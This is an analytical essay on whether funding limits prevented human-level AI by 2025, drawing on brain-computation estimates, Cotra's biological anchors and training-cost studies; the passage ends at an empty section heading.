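# Whether there was enough money to build human-level AI by 2025

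## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Human-level AI is an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do, at least as well as they do it. Writers also call it strong AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nobody had built one by 2010, and guesses about when it would arrive ranged from about ten years to several centuries away. A few researchers predicted it would arrive around 2025. One objection was that building it by then would take more money than developers had or were willing to spend. This objection has no standard version, and the people who called money the obstacle meant different things by it. Testing it requires specifying a price, a date, what the money was supposed to buy, and who might have paid.

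### A project that lacked $25 million

In October 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel estimated the cost of his own project. He and his colleagues had just finished a 900-page book on a design called CogPrime, which they were building as open-source software under the name OpenCog. He thought about 40% of the design existed in code. To finish it at a reasonable speed, he wanted 33 people: ten AI programmers, five programmers to make the software run efficiently across many machines, ten people for robots and virtual worlds, and a small group of testers, managers and support staff. They would cost about $130,000 each per year, including overheads, or $4.3 million in total. Hardware and an office raised the total to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. He thought $13 million would be enough outside the United States, or $10 million with more local staff.

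Salaries made up about 86% of this budget (own arithmetic). The remaining $700,000 a year had to cover both computers and the office, which fits Goertzel's belief that the computers of 2010 were already good enough.

The $25 million would have bought what Goertzel called an "AGI toddler", which falls short of human-level AI as defined above. It would have had something like a small child's abilities and operated in a robot or a virtual world, where its makers could teach and study it. Goertzel suspected that getting from the toddler to a machine scientist would not take much longer, but he did not estimate the cost of that step. He also acknowledged that the toddler might take eight years instead of five, and that the design still contained several unsolved problems, each about the size of a doctoral thesis.

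Goertzel said that funding was what he lacked, but he described the sum as pocket change for many people. He said he had met some of them, and that they would have paid if they had been confident of success. A striking demonstration might have given them that confidence, but he needed their money to produce it.

Armstrong and Sotala, who sorted predictions about AI into types, call a claim of this form a plan, meaning a prediction that a particular scheme will succeed if someone decides to carry it out. The absence of human-level AI in 2025 can neither refute nor support a plan that nobody paid for. Some people also doubted that money was the obstacle. In an online discussion of OpenCog's roadmap, which scheduled full human-level AGI for 2019 to 2021, one programmer compared the attempt to building an aeroplane with Neolithic tools. On that view, the $25 million would have paid for five years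 of work without producing toddler-level AI.

OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the laboratory's leaders started in early 2017 to calculate how much computation AGI might need. They concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. The non-profit had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk, one of its founders, and more than $90 million from other donors. In December 2018 Musk wrote to his former colleagues that several hundred million would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI released this account while Musk was suing it, and it had an interest in showing that it could not have stayed a non-profit. However, Musk wrote the email years before the lawsuit.

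A shortage of money counts against a forecast of human-level AI by 2025 only if the sum needed was more than any developer could or would spend. Goertzel made a much weaker claim. He complained that nobody gave a small sum to the people he thought could use it, which could be true even if others had plenty of money to spare. Even OpenAI's version is too weak, because its leaders doubted only that a non-profit could raise enough, and they responded by setting up a company that could take investment.

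### Forecasts that made 2025 a live date

The best-known forecast came from Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. The blogger Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reported that Legg expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. Neither Legg nor Al Fin mentioned a shortage of money. Legg thought that computers capable of 10^18 FLOP per second would be commonplace by 2020, so "computer power is unlikely to be the issue anymore", and the remaining problem was to find the right algorithms. Al Fin did not believe that human intelligence was algorithmic at all, and so expected optimistic dates such as 2025 to fail.

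A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Legg's figure is a rate, so the total computation is that rate multiplied by how long the machine runs. At 10^18 FLOP per second, a computer performs about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year (own arithmetic).

At the end of 2011 Legg restated his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards later years. The most likely single year (the peak) was 2025, and the mean was 2028. In an interview that year, according to a later report in TIME, he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. People who cite him for 2025 are therefore citing the peak, not the year by which he thought success more likely than not. A log-normal curve that starts at the end of 2011 and has that peak and mean puts between a third and two fifths of its probability before the end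 of 2025 (own arithmetic).

A few years later, a software engineer who supported OpenCog used ordinary project planning to arrive at 2025. He guessed that the team could implement such a design in about ten years with the resources it had, then added 50%, a common rule of thumb for software, to get fifteen. He went back to ten because he argued that researchers' time and money were the limiting factor, and that a dramatic demonstration might soon bring in more of both. He thought a couple of years would be enough with an unlimited budget. His date therefore depended on better funding, so an opponent could have accepted everything he believed about the design and still rejected 2025 because they didn't expect the money to come.

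By 2017 the most ambitious forecasts depended on computing hardware. In an email to Musk that year, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, the laboratory's research lead, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that AGI "can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment would use so much computation that, with the right algorithm, researchers would have a real chance of waking up to AGI. He expected finding the algorithm to take another two to four years of experiments. Counting from 2017, that puts the earliest date between 2023 and 2025 (own arithmetic). He called funding the biggest factor outside the laboratory's direct control.

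Turchin, in *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, used money as an argument for an early date. AI budgets were growing and developers were buying specialised chips, so the computation available for research was rising faster than Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years) would imply. But he did not treat an early date as likely. He read a 2017 expert poll as giving a 12.5% chance of human-level AI before 2027, rising by about 1.25 percentage points a year, which comes to roughly 11% by the end of 2025 (own arithmetic). Few who took 2025 seriously predicted it with confidence, so a financial objection only had to explain why a possible date would pass without human-level AI.

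### The argument in premises

Put as strongly as its logic allows, the financial objection runs as follows, where C stands for a sum of money.

1. Building human-level AI by the methods that developers know how to price costs at least C.
2. Nothing cheaper would do.
3. No developer could spend C, or would spend it, early enough to finish by 2025.
4. So nobody would build human-level AI by 2025.

C has to cover everything a developer pays to arrive at the system. Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training means giving the network examples or practice and gradually changing those numbers until its output improves. Running the finished model means using the numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. A developer pays for training once per model, but pays for running every time someone uses it. The final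 training run is the long computation that produces the released model. Counting only that run would set C too low, because the developer also pays for experiments, failed runs, data gathering and years of salaries before it.

An estimate below C for the same methods would refute the first premise. The passage of time might also refute it, because a dollar buys more computation each year and a price that was right for 2015 may be far too high for 2024. An estimate used to support the premise also has to be a minimum. Sutskever's $10 billion does not qualify, because he offered it as a maximum, and only for hardware. If he was right, the figure counts against the objection once one developer is able and willing to spend that much.

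The claim that no cheaper method would work is much harder to support, because it covers methods that nobody has thought of. One cheap system that worked would refute it. Many failed cheap projects would support it without proving it, and would support it less if they never received the small sums requested for them. It is also hard to separate a lack of ideas from a lack of money. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI could not build human-level AI because it lacked key ideas, and that large clusters of computers mattered less. Seventeen months later he still listed several missing ideas, but he now argued that researchers would find them if they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in about a week, much as physicists make discoveries with a big enough particle accelerator. If that is correct, part of C is the price of finding the method. If it is wrong, no value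 of C is high enough, because the problem is scientific rather than financial.

The third premise can be tested against accounts and spending records. It makes one claim about whether developers could pay and another about whether they would, and evidence against one doesn't necessarily refute the other. A company with C in the bank shows that a developer could have paid, but only a company that committed C to the work shows that one would. The whole sum didn't have to come from a budget for human-level AI. In 2018 OpenAI pointed out that most neural-network computation went into running models for users, so companies could use chips bought for that purpose to train models instead. It put the world's total spending on hardware at $1 trillion a year and judged absolute limits to be far away. The objection is therefore hard to defend as a claim about what the world could afford. As a claim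 about willingness, it was more plausible in 2010, when Goertzel could not raise a sum smaller than what large technology companies now spend on AI in a day.

A human-level system in operation at the end of 2025 would refute the conclusion and at least one premise. The absence of such a system proves much less, because the conclusion can be true while the reasons given for it are false. Developers might, for instance, have had plenty of money and not known what to build. Anyone who says that lack of money was the obstacle also claims that spending C in time would have been enough. The informative test of that claim is a developer who spent C before the deadline and still had no human-level AI. A defender could always reply that the true price must have been higher, so the estimate of C has to come from evidence about computation, data and staff, not from the failure to produce the result.

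### Three strengths of "human-level"

How much money it takes to build human-level AI depends on how the term is defined. The weakest definition in common use requires only that a system can pass as a person in conversation, which is the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In his 2017 email, Sutskever expected convincing chatbots within three years, but none that would pass Turing's test. The test is a flawed standard for human-level AI because a system may imitate a competent person for an hour without being able to do that person's job.

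A stronger reading of the claim requires a system that can do people's jobs. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, whose definition Open Philanthropy adopted in its work on forecasting, require a system that can do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. Many professions involve physical work, so a version suited to software requires the system to do most knowledge work, meaning work that a person can do at a computer. Legg now uses a similar standard. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his "minimal AGI" as an agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. His "full AGI" also covers exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories, and he expects it three to six years after the minimal kind. His 2011 forecast also gave a 50% chance by 2028, but he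 now applies those figures to the lower of his two standards.

On the strongest reading of "human-level AI", unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies AI forecasting, reports that two large expert surveys used this definition. The group thinks "every" is too strict, since a few diners who insist on a human waiter should not determine whether AI has reached human level. A fairer standard is that machines can do nearly all work at human cost or less.

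A system could match people in ability and still cost too much to replace them. AI Impacts gives the example of one that costs ten billion dollars a year to run. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, Grace (2015) argued that human-level AI at any price could plausibly come years before human-level AI at the price of a human, and that people often imagine the two arriving together because they lack separate terms for them. The financial objection is about the cost of building. Under the two weaker readings, a system counts as built even if it is ruinously expensive to run. The strongest reading also requires its developer to bring down the running cost, which may take more research and so raise C.

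If a forecast doesn't state its standard, forecasters and their critics can disagree about whether it came true even after the date has passed. In 2024 Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The retrospective *2025 in AI predictions* graded this as mostly false, noting that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to grade. The programmer Victor Taelin avoided this problem when he offered to bet on AGI by the end of 2025, defining it as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof-checking program as competently as he does. That bet is easy to settle, but it tests only one skill.

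The forecasts also don't specify whether they mean the start or the end of 2025. Using 31 December gives forecasters the benefit of the doubt and developers the most time to find the money. The test is whether some developer had actually built a human-level system by that date. The expert surveys asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, but feasibility is the wrong test for an argument about funding. If engineers had known how to build the system and nobody had paid for it, the financial objection would have been right.

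## Estimating how much computation a human-level system needs

Developers have to buy the computation they use to train a neural network, so C depends on how much a human-level system needs. Nobody has built such a system, so forecasters have based their estimates on the closest things that exist, the human brain and AI models that fall short of human level.

The older brain estimates cover only the speed needed to keep up with a person, in FLOP per second. Training requires a total number of FLOP, which is usually far more than the finished system uses on any one task. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

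### How fast a brain computes

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did part of its job. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and detects edges and movement. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it would need 10^14 instructions a second.

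Moravec revised his estimate twice. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s he got 10^12 by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by counting neurons and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, which raised the estimate another tenfold.

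The retina also does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, at least ten thousand times his figure for the retina (own arithmetic). Carlsmith scaled those networks up to the whole brain and got 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second, but he gave the result little weight because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

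The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, based his estimate on the brain's connections rather than the retina. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The *SingularityisNear Appendix* (2005), part of his later book, gives a rounded figure of 10^16. The weak point is the figure of 200 calculations per second. Carlsmith thought that an average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second. If a connection computes only when a signal arrives, that rate reduces Kurzweil's total to between 10^13 and 10^14 (own arithmetic).

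Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and added up the computation needed to reproduce ordinary signalling between neurons, learning, and all other signals. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), a shorter account, gives the working. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. At the firing rates he assumed, synapses receive a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought that learning would plausibly fit in the same range and that the other signals would add little. He judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10%.

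The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) had argued that the brain does much more computation than this. He wrote that proteins and local electric potentials process information even in neurons that do not fire, and that a single feature of the brain's connections could raise its computation by several orders of magnitude. In Carlsmith's framework, however, whatever happens inside a cell affects the brain's performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends to others, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out much of the chemistry. How much arithmetic that takes is still an open question. If every neuron needed a network as detailed as one very detailed model of a single neuron, the brain would require about 10^21 FLOP per second.

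AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures the brain's communication instead of its arithmetic, because large computers often do more work moving information than calculating with it, and the brain may too. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, the number of links in a network along which signals pass each second. AI Impacts multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 signals per second, which gives between 0.18 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The best supercomputer in November 2014 reached 0.23 × 10^14 TEPS, which was already within that range. The comparison works only if one step along a computer's network is equivalent to one nerve signal, and it leaves out communication within neurons. The TEPS estimate also can't be converted into FLOP without assuming how much arithmetic goes with each signal.

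None of these figures is a minimum. Carlsmith compared his task to working out how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only bridge in town. That bridge can show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. If 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, computers were already fast enough by 2020. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second that year, enough to run about 400 such systems at once (own arithmetic), leaving aside memory and the missing software. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil called the arrival of the software more controversial than the arrival of the hardware.

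### From a childhood to the whole of evolution

The simplest estimate of training computation treats growing up as a training run. The blog Astral Codex Ten (2022) multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by the roughly 10^9 seconds of childhood and adolescence to get 10^24 FLOP. Carlsmith's full range of speeds would give 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP (own arithmetic).

Developers passed 10^24 FLOP without reaching human level. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and PaLM, which Google released in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24. The likely reason 10^24 was not enough is that evolution shaped a child's brain to expect certain kinds of information and learn quickly from them, whereas a neural network starts with random numbers.

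The best-known attempt to allow for this is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation a developer would need, using the methods of 2020, to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition concerns AI's effects rather than whether it can match people at every kind of work, so her figures apply only approximately to human-level AI. She based the estimate on six biological anchors, weighting each by how plausible she found it. When she posted the report, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

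According to a guide to the anchors by the research group Epoch AI, the lifetime anchor counts the brain's computation from birth to age 32. Cotra's median for it was 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times the simple product above. She raised the median partly because engineered designs are usually less efficient than evolved ones, and partly because a low figure would have meant that existing projects already had a substantial chance of producing transformative AI. She still gave this anchor only 5% of the weight.

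At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds, with about 10^20 alive at any moment. The estimate assumes each performed about 10^5 FLOP per second, the figure for a nematode worm, because worms vastly outnumber other animals. The product is 10^41 FLOP. Cotra gave this anchor a 10% weight. It includes computation that had nothing to do with the evolution of human intelligence, so it makes more sense as an extreme upper figure than as a forecast.

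Three of the anchors describe neural networks with about the computing power of a brain. Cotra multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by ten, again because engineered designs tend to be less efficient. She assumed one parameter, or adjustable number, for every 10 FLOP per second, which gives a network with 10^15 parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3. Larger networks need more training examples. By extending the pattern from smaller networks, she arrived at a total of roughly

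training computation = H × 10^30 FLOP,

where H is the effective horizon length. This is the amount of experience, in seconds, that it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. The seconds are subjective: one second is the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in a second. Someone playing a slot machine learns the result almost at once, but someone who starts a company may wait ten years. Even if H is one second, the formula implies 10^14 seconds of experience, or about three million years (own arithmetic).

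Nobody knew which horizon human-level work requires, so Cotra used three ranges. The short one, up to about 17 minutes, centres on 10^32 FLOP. The medium one, up to about 12 days, centres on 3 × 10^34, and the long one, up to about 32 years, on 10^37. Astral Codex Ten gives 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36, which are the values at the bottom of each range (own arithmetic). Epoch AI reports that Cotra gave the short horizon a weight of 15%, the medium 30% and the long 20%. Astral Codex Ten reports 20%, 30% and 15%, which also total 65%.

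The remaining anchor starts from the human genome, which holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. Cotra assumed a network with that many parameters and a long horizon, meaning that each version must run for a long time before anyone can judge it, and got 10^33 FLOP. She gave this anchor a weight of 10%. Genome size is a poor guide to intelligence, since the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times as large as ours, and developers do not train models in any similar way. Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were too low. When the weights are added up from the lowest anchor, the total passes 50% at the medium-horizon anchor (own arithmetic).

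Cotra was estimating a date, which is not very sensitive to these numbers. Astral Codex Ten changed her weights and several other inputs, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. She expected the computation available to developers to grow exponentially, so a requirement a thousand times higher would delay the result by only some years. But the price of meeting the requirement in 2025 rises in proportion to it, so that price would be a thousand times higher.

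In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra wrote that her model had given about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. She had since moved her own median earlier, to 2040.

### Extending the curve of existing models

A forecaster can also ignore biology, plot the performance of existing models against the computation used to train them, and extend the curve to human level. Epoch AI gave the regularity of such curves as one reason to treat computation as the main input. However, nobody has established what level of performance on these curves counts as human level.

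Ratings measure the skill of chess players and programs. A program whose method stays the same needs exponentially more computation to keep raising its rating. If other kinds of work behave similarly, a small mistake about where human level lies would change the estimate of the FLOP needed by several orders of magnitude. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy made this point in a discussion of Cotra's report and asked whether anyone had an equivalent of chess ratings for real life.

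The nearest candidate comes from METR, an organisation that measures how long people would need for the tasks AI systems can complete. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, AI systems had by then mastered most tasks that take people seconds, were moving through those that take hours, and were close to those that take a full day. But the task length that counts as human-level remains a guess. Part of the recent gain also came from letting models compute for longer when they answer, so training computation no longer reliably predicts performance.

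The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo did give a number. He thought 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with the methods of 2020, and challenged doubters to say what would stop systems trained with that much computation from transforming the world. He reported that Cotra gave a 50% chance that it would be enough. He was reasoning from imagined systems, not from a fitted curve, but his figure falls between Cotra's medium-horizon and long-horizon estimates.

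### Whether the methods can be left out of the calculation

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach because he did not trust the anchors and expected researchers to find a new method that would make the calculation irrelevant. More materials would not have enabled anyone to build an aeroplane in 1900, but by 1920 engineers had learned how. On this view, a brain shows that intelligence is possible but not how much computation a different method would use.

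In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman defended computation as the measure, replying that it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. More computation also helps researchers find better methods, because they can run more experiments. Kosoy, unconvinced, argued that older methods do not catch up with newer ones however much computation they get, and doubted that a 1960s-style chatbot could be scaled up until it competed with GPT-3.

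Mark Xu offered a way to reconcile the two. He suggested that each method keeps improving with more computation over some range, beyond which more adds little, and that new methods mostly extend the range. If researchers find new methods at a steady pace, a forecaster can extend the overall trend without knowing what the next method will be. Kosoy answered that this might justify treating the brain's computation as an upper limit, but not Cotra's neural-network anchors, which assume that the methods of 2020 would still work at the size of a brain. Xu conceded that the starting estimate could be as wrong as a 1950 estimate of the electrical power that human-level AI would need.

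Paul Christiano tested how much methods matter in chess by comparing Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a much later program. With the later program, a team could have won in 1995 using about 50 times less computation. With later hardware, it could have won for far less than a thousandth of the cost, so hardware looked more important. But when he asked what it would take to reach the standard of 2015, methods looked more important, because the old program could not reach it at any practical scale. Forecasting human-level AI resembles the question about 2015 more than the one about 1995, since existing methods have not yet reached human level.

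Cotra's approach has held up better than Yudkowsky expected. According to Astral Codex Ten, no change of method large enough to upset it had occurred by 2026, and performance had mostly kept rising predictably with scale. Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's model implied, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because researchers would find better ones, and the retrospective says he was right about the direction of the error. Holden Karnofsky, whose foundation had commissioned Cotra's report, called it the forecast he found most informative in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, though he saw its many uncertain assumptions as a weakness.

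Cotra's estimate is something like a soft upper bound, because it is based on training one big model, which Epoch AI describes as an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI. The financial objection depends on a minimum, which her estimate doesn't provide.

### Why the requirement falls every year

Methods also improve in small steps, each of which lowers the computation needed for a given result. Cotra relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The best of the later designs needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation needed therefore halved every 16 months, which means efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.7 a year (own arithmetic).

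Cotra assumed a slower rate, with the computation needed halving every two to three years. Image classification was a narrow task with a clear score, so researchers could work on it directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could measure whether a change reduced the computation needed to train one, and progress might require gains in several areas at once. She also said that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other, though it turned out to matter most. The retrospective compares her assumption that efficiency would improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year with Epoch AI's later measurement of 3.0. It attributes the gap to the choice of task: AlexNet's performance was easy to match by 2019, so most of the savings had already been found, while harder tasks leave much more room for them. A later recalculation put Epoch AI's figures for efficiency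 and for the growth of computation into an updated version of Cotra's model and got 2030 as the date for AGI.

The rate is still disputed, with estimates from about 3 to about 60 times a year. Over five years, Cotra's rate of 1.3 divides a requirement by about 4, a rate of 3 divides it by 243, and a rate of 60 divides it by nearly 800 million (own arithmetic). A rate of 60 lowers the medium-horizon anchor from 3 × 10^34 FLOP to about 4 × 10^25, not far above what PaLM used. But it also lowers the lifetime anchor to about 10^19 FLOP, several thousand times less than GPT-3 used in 2020. Developers have trained models with far more computation than that without reaching human level, so the lifetime anchor and a rate of 60 cannot both be right.

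The highest of these rates are open to doubt because researchers measure efficiency by how little computation a new model needs to match a level that an older one has already reached. Reaching a level for the first time is a different problem, as Cotra's caution about untested targets implies. She also capped the total saving at about a hundredfold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. If efficiency tripled every year, developers would reach that cap in a little over four years (own arithmetic), so the measured rate could not have continued to the end of 2025 if her cap was right.

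The table applies a threefold annual rate for five years and ignores the caps (own arithmetic). The childhood figure stays the same because it is based on the brain's activity and doesn't depend on 2020 methods. The weights are Cotra's, and the table gives both reported values where accounts of them differ.

| Basis of the estimate | Weight | FLOP with 2020 methods | FLOP at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
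| Brain speed × childhood | none | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 10^28 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% or 20% | 10^32 | 4 × 10^29 |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 10^33 | 4 × 10^30 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 10^32 |
| Judgement from imagined large systems | none | 10^35 | 4 × 10^32 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% or 15% | 10^37 | 4 × 10^34 |
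| Evolution anchor | 10% | 10^41 | 4 × 10^38 |

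## Pricing the computation

Converting these requirements into dollars takes a price per FLOP, and developers rarely publish what they paid to train a model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates the training costs of 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. The estimates mainly cover the final training run, which developers carry out on thousands of specialised chips. Most are Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), though Google uses its own chips, called TPUs.

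### The value that a training run uses up

A developer can reuse the same chips after a run, so counting their full price towards one model would overstate that model's cost. Cottier and colleagues instead calculated each model's amortised cost, which includes only the value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity.

The researchers began with the price of an installed chip. The server around a chip multiplies its price by about 1.64, and the network between servers multiplies that by another 1.23. Nvidia's A100, which sold for $15,000 in 2020, therefore cost about $30,000 installed (own arithmetic). Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so the researchers used a price of about $5,000 each, between the likely cost of making one and the price of a comparable GPU.

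Chips lose value because newer ones do more computation for the same money. Price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, had been improving by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, and Cottier and colleagues assumed that older chips lost value at the same rate. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so after one year a chip keeps 10^−0.14 of its value, or about 72%. When training starts, each chip is worth

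starting value = installed price × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available).

The run then uses up part of that value:

amortised hardware cost = starting value × 0.32 × chip-hours / 8,760.

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, and a year has 8,760 hours. The factor 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. It is a straight-line approximation in which a chip loses 32% of its starting value over a full year of use. The exact loss is 28%, but most runs last weeks or months, and the difference is small over such periods.

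They calculated the cost of electricity by multiplying the chip-hours by the hardware's rated power, the share of that rating it draws in practice (about 75% for GPUs), a factor for cooling and power distribution, and the industrial price of electricity. On average, electricity made up 9% of the amortised cost, the chips 44%, the rest of the servers 29% and the network 17%.

The most expensive model in the study was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Its final run had an amortised cost of $40 million, but the hardware would have cost $800 million to buy, a gap the formulas explain. OpenAI finished training in August 2022. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the length of the run at 90 to 100 days. If the chips were A100s available from August 2020, they had lost 43% of their value before training began, which leaves about $455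 million. A 95-day run uses up 8.4% of that, or $38 million, and electricity makes up roughly the rest of the $40 million (own arithmetic).

These estimates are rough. Cottier and colleagues thought the amortised cost of a model trained on GPUs could be from 0.3 to 4 times their figure, and the purchase cost from half to double. They could check only two models against reported spending. For Meta's language model OPT-175B, they estimated an amortised cost of $700,000, but Meta's logbook implies $1.98 million, almost three times as much. For BLOOM, another language model, they estimated $800,000 to $900,000, and the size of its grant implies about $1.2 million for the final run.

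The method also leaves out data-centre buildings, the staff who run them and interest on loans. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* suggests that these omissions matter, because a one-gigawatt AI data centre needs about $38 billion up front and servers make up only 60% of the total cost of owning it.

### Renting, owning and buying

Many developers rent their computers from cloud companies, so Cottier and colleagues also estimated costs by multiplying each model's chip-hours by a rental price. They used the rate for a three-year commitment because the quotes they obtained showed that customers can negotiate prices well below the list price. These estimates were about twice the amortised costs on average. At that ratio, renting the computers for GPT-4's final run would have cost around $80 million (own arithmetic).

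The right figure depends on who is paying. A company that owns a data centre and has other work for it gives up about $40 million of value by training GPT-4. A developer with no hardware pays the rental price. But before the run can start, the developer, the company it rents from or their investors must spend $800 million on chips.

The acquisition cost is the hardest test of whether anyone could raise the money, and it applies directly to a developer that cannot rent hardware. OpenAI, by contrast, used Microsoft's data centres and owned no significant amount of computing hardware in 2024, according to Epoch AI. A developer that buys the hardware can also use it to train far more than one model. Lee estimated in December 2025 that a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

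### From the final run to the whole project

The sum C includes experiments and failed runs, and Cottier and colleagues looked for evidence of how much computation these take. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone took about 14% as much computation as the main run. BLOOM's developers used about 63% of their computation on smaller models, and the OPT-175B team put its total cost at roughly twice that of its largest run. Based on cases like these, Cottier and colleagues assumed that a whole project takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation of its final run, with a median of 2.2. That raised GPT-4's amortised hardware cost to $90 million, and staff costs brought the total above $100 million.

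Later evidence suggests a larger multiple. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024. The final runs of models it released accounted for 9.6% of this spending, so the total was about ten times the cost of those runs (own arithmetic). Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending to go public. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

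The OpenAI figure is based on press reports of documents that the company showed to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. The reported costs were $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which puts the research cost at $2 billion for 2024. The cost of the final training runs is no more certain. For GPT-4.5, one of the main models of that period, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The cost is $130 million using all the low values and $1.2 billion using all the high ones (own arithmetic).

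The multiple of ten also covers more than the 2024 paper measured. Cottier and colleagues estimated the computation behind a particular model, whereas OpenAI's $5 billion included research for later models and ideas that failed. The multiple is also in dollars rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. The broader figure is more relevant to the financial objection, because a developer that doesn't yet know how to build human-level AI has to pay for experiments as well as the final run. Denain and Wu point out that companies behind the leaders can copy what works and skip some of the experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, though Z.ai's doesn't, and the first company to build human-level AI would have nobody to copy.

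OpenAI's spending on experiments kept growing even when its final training runs did not grow. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less computation in its final training run than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's projected spending on research and development computation rose to about $9 billion that year.

### Whether the billion-dollar run has arrived

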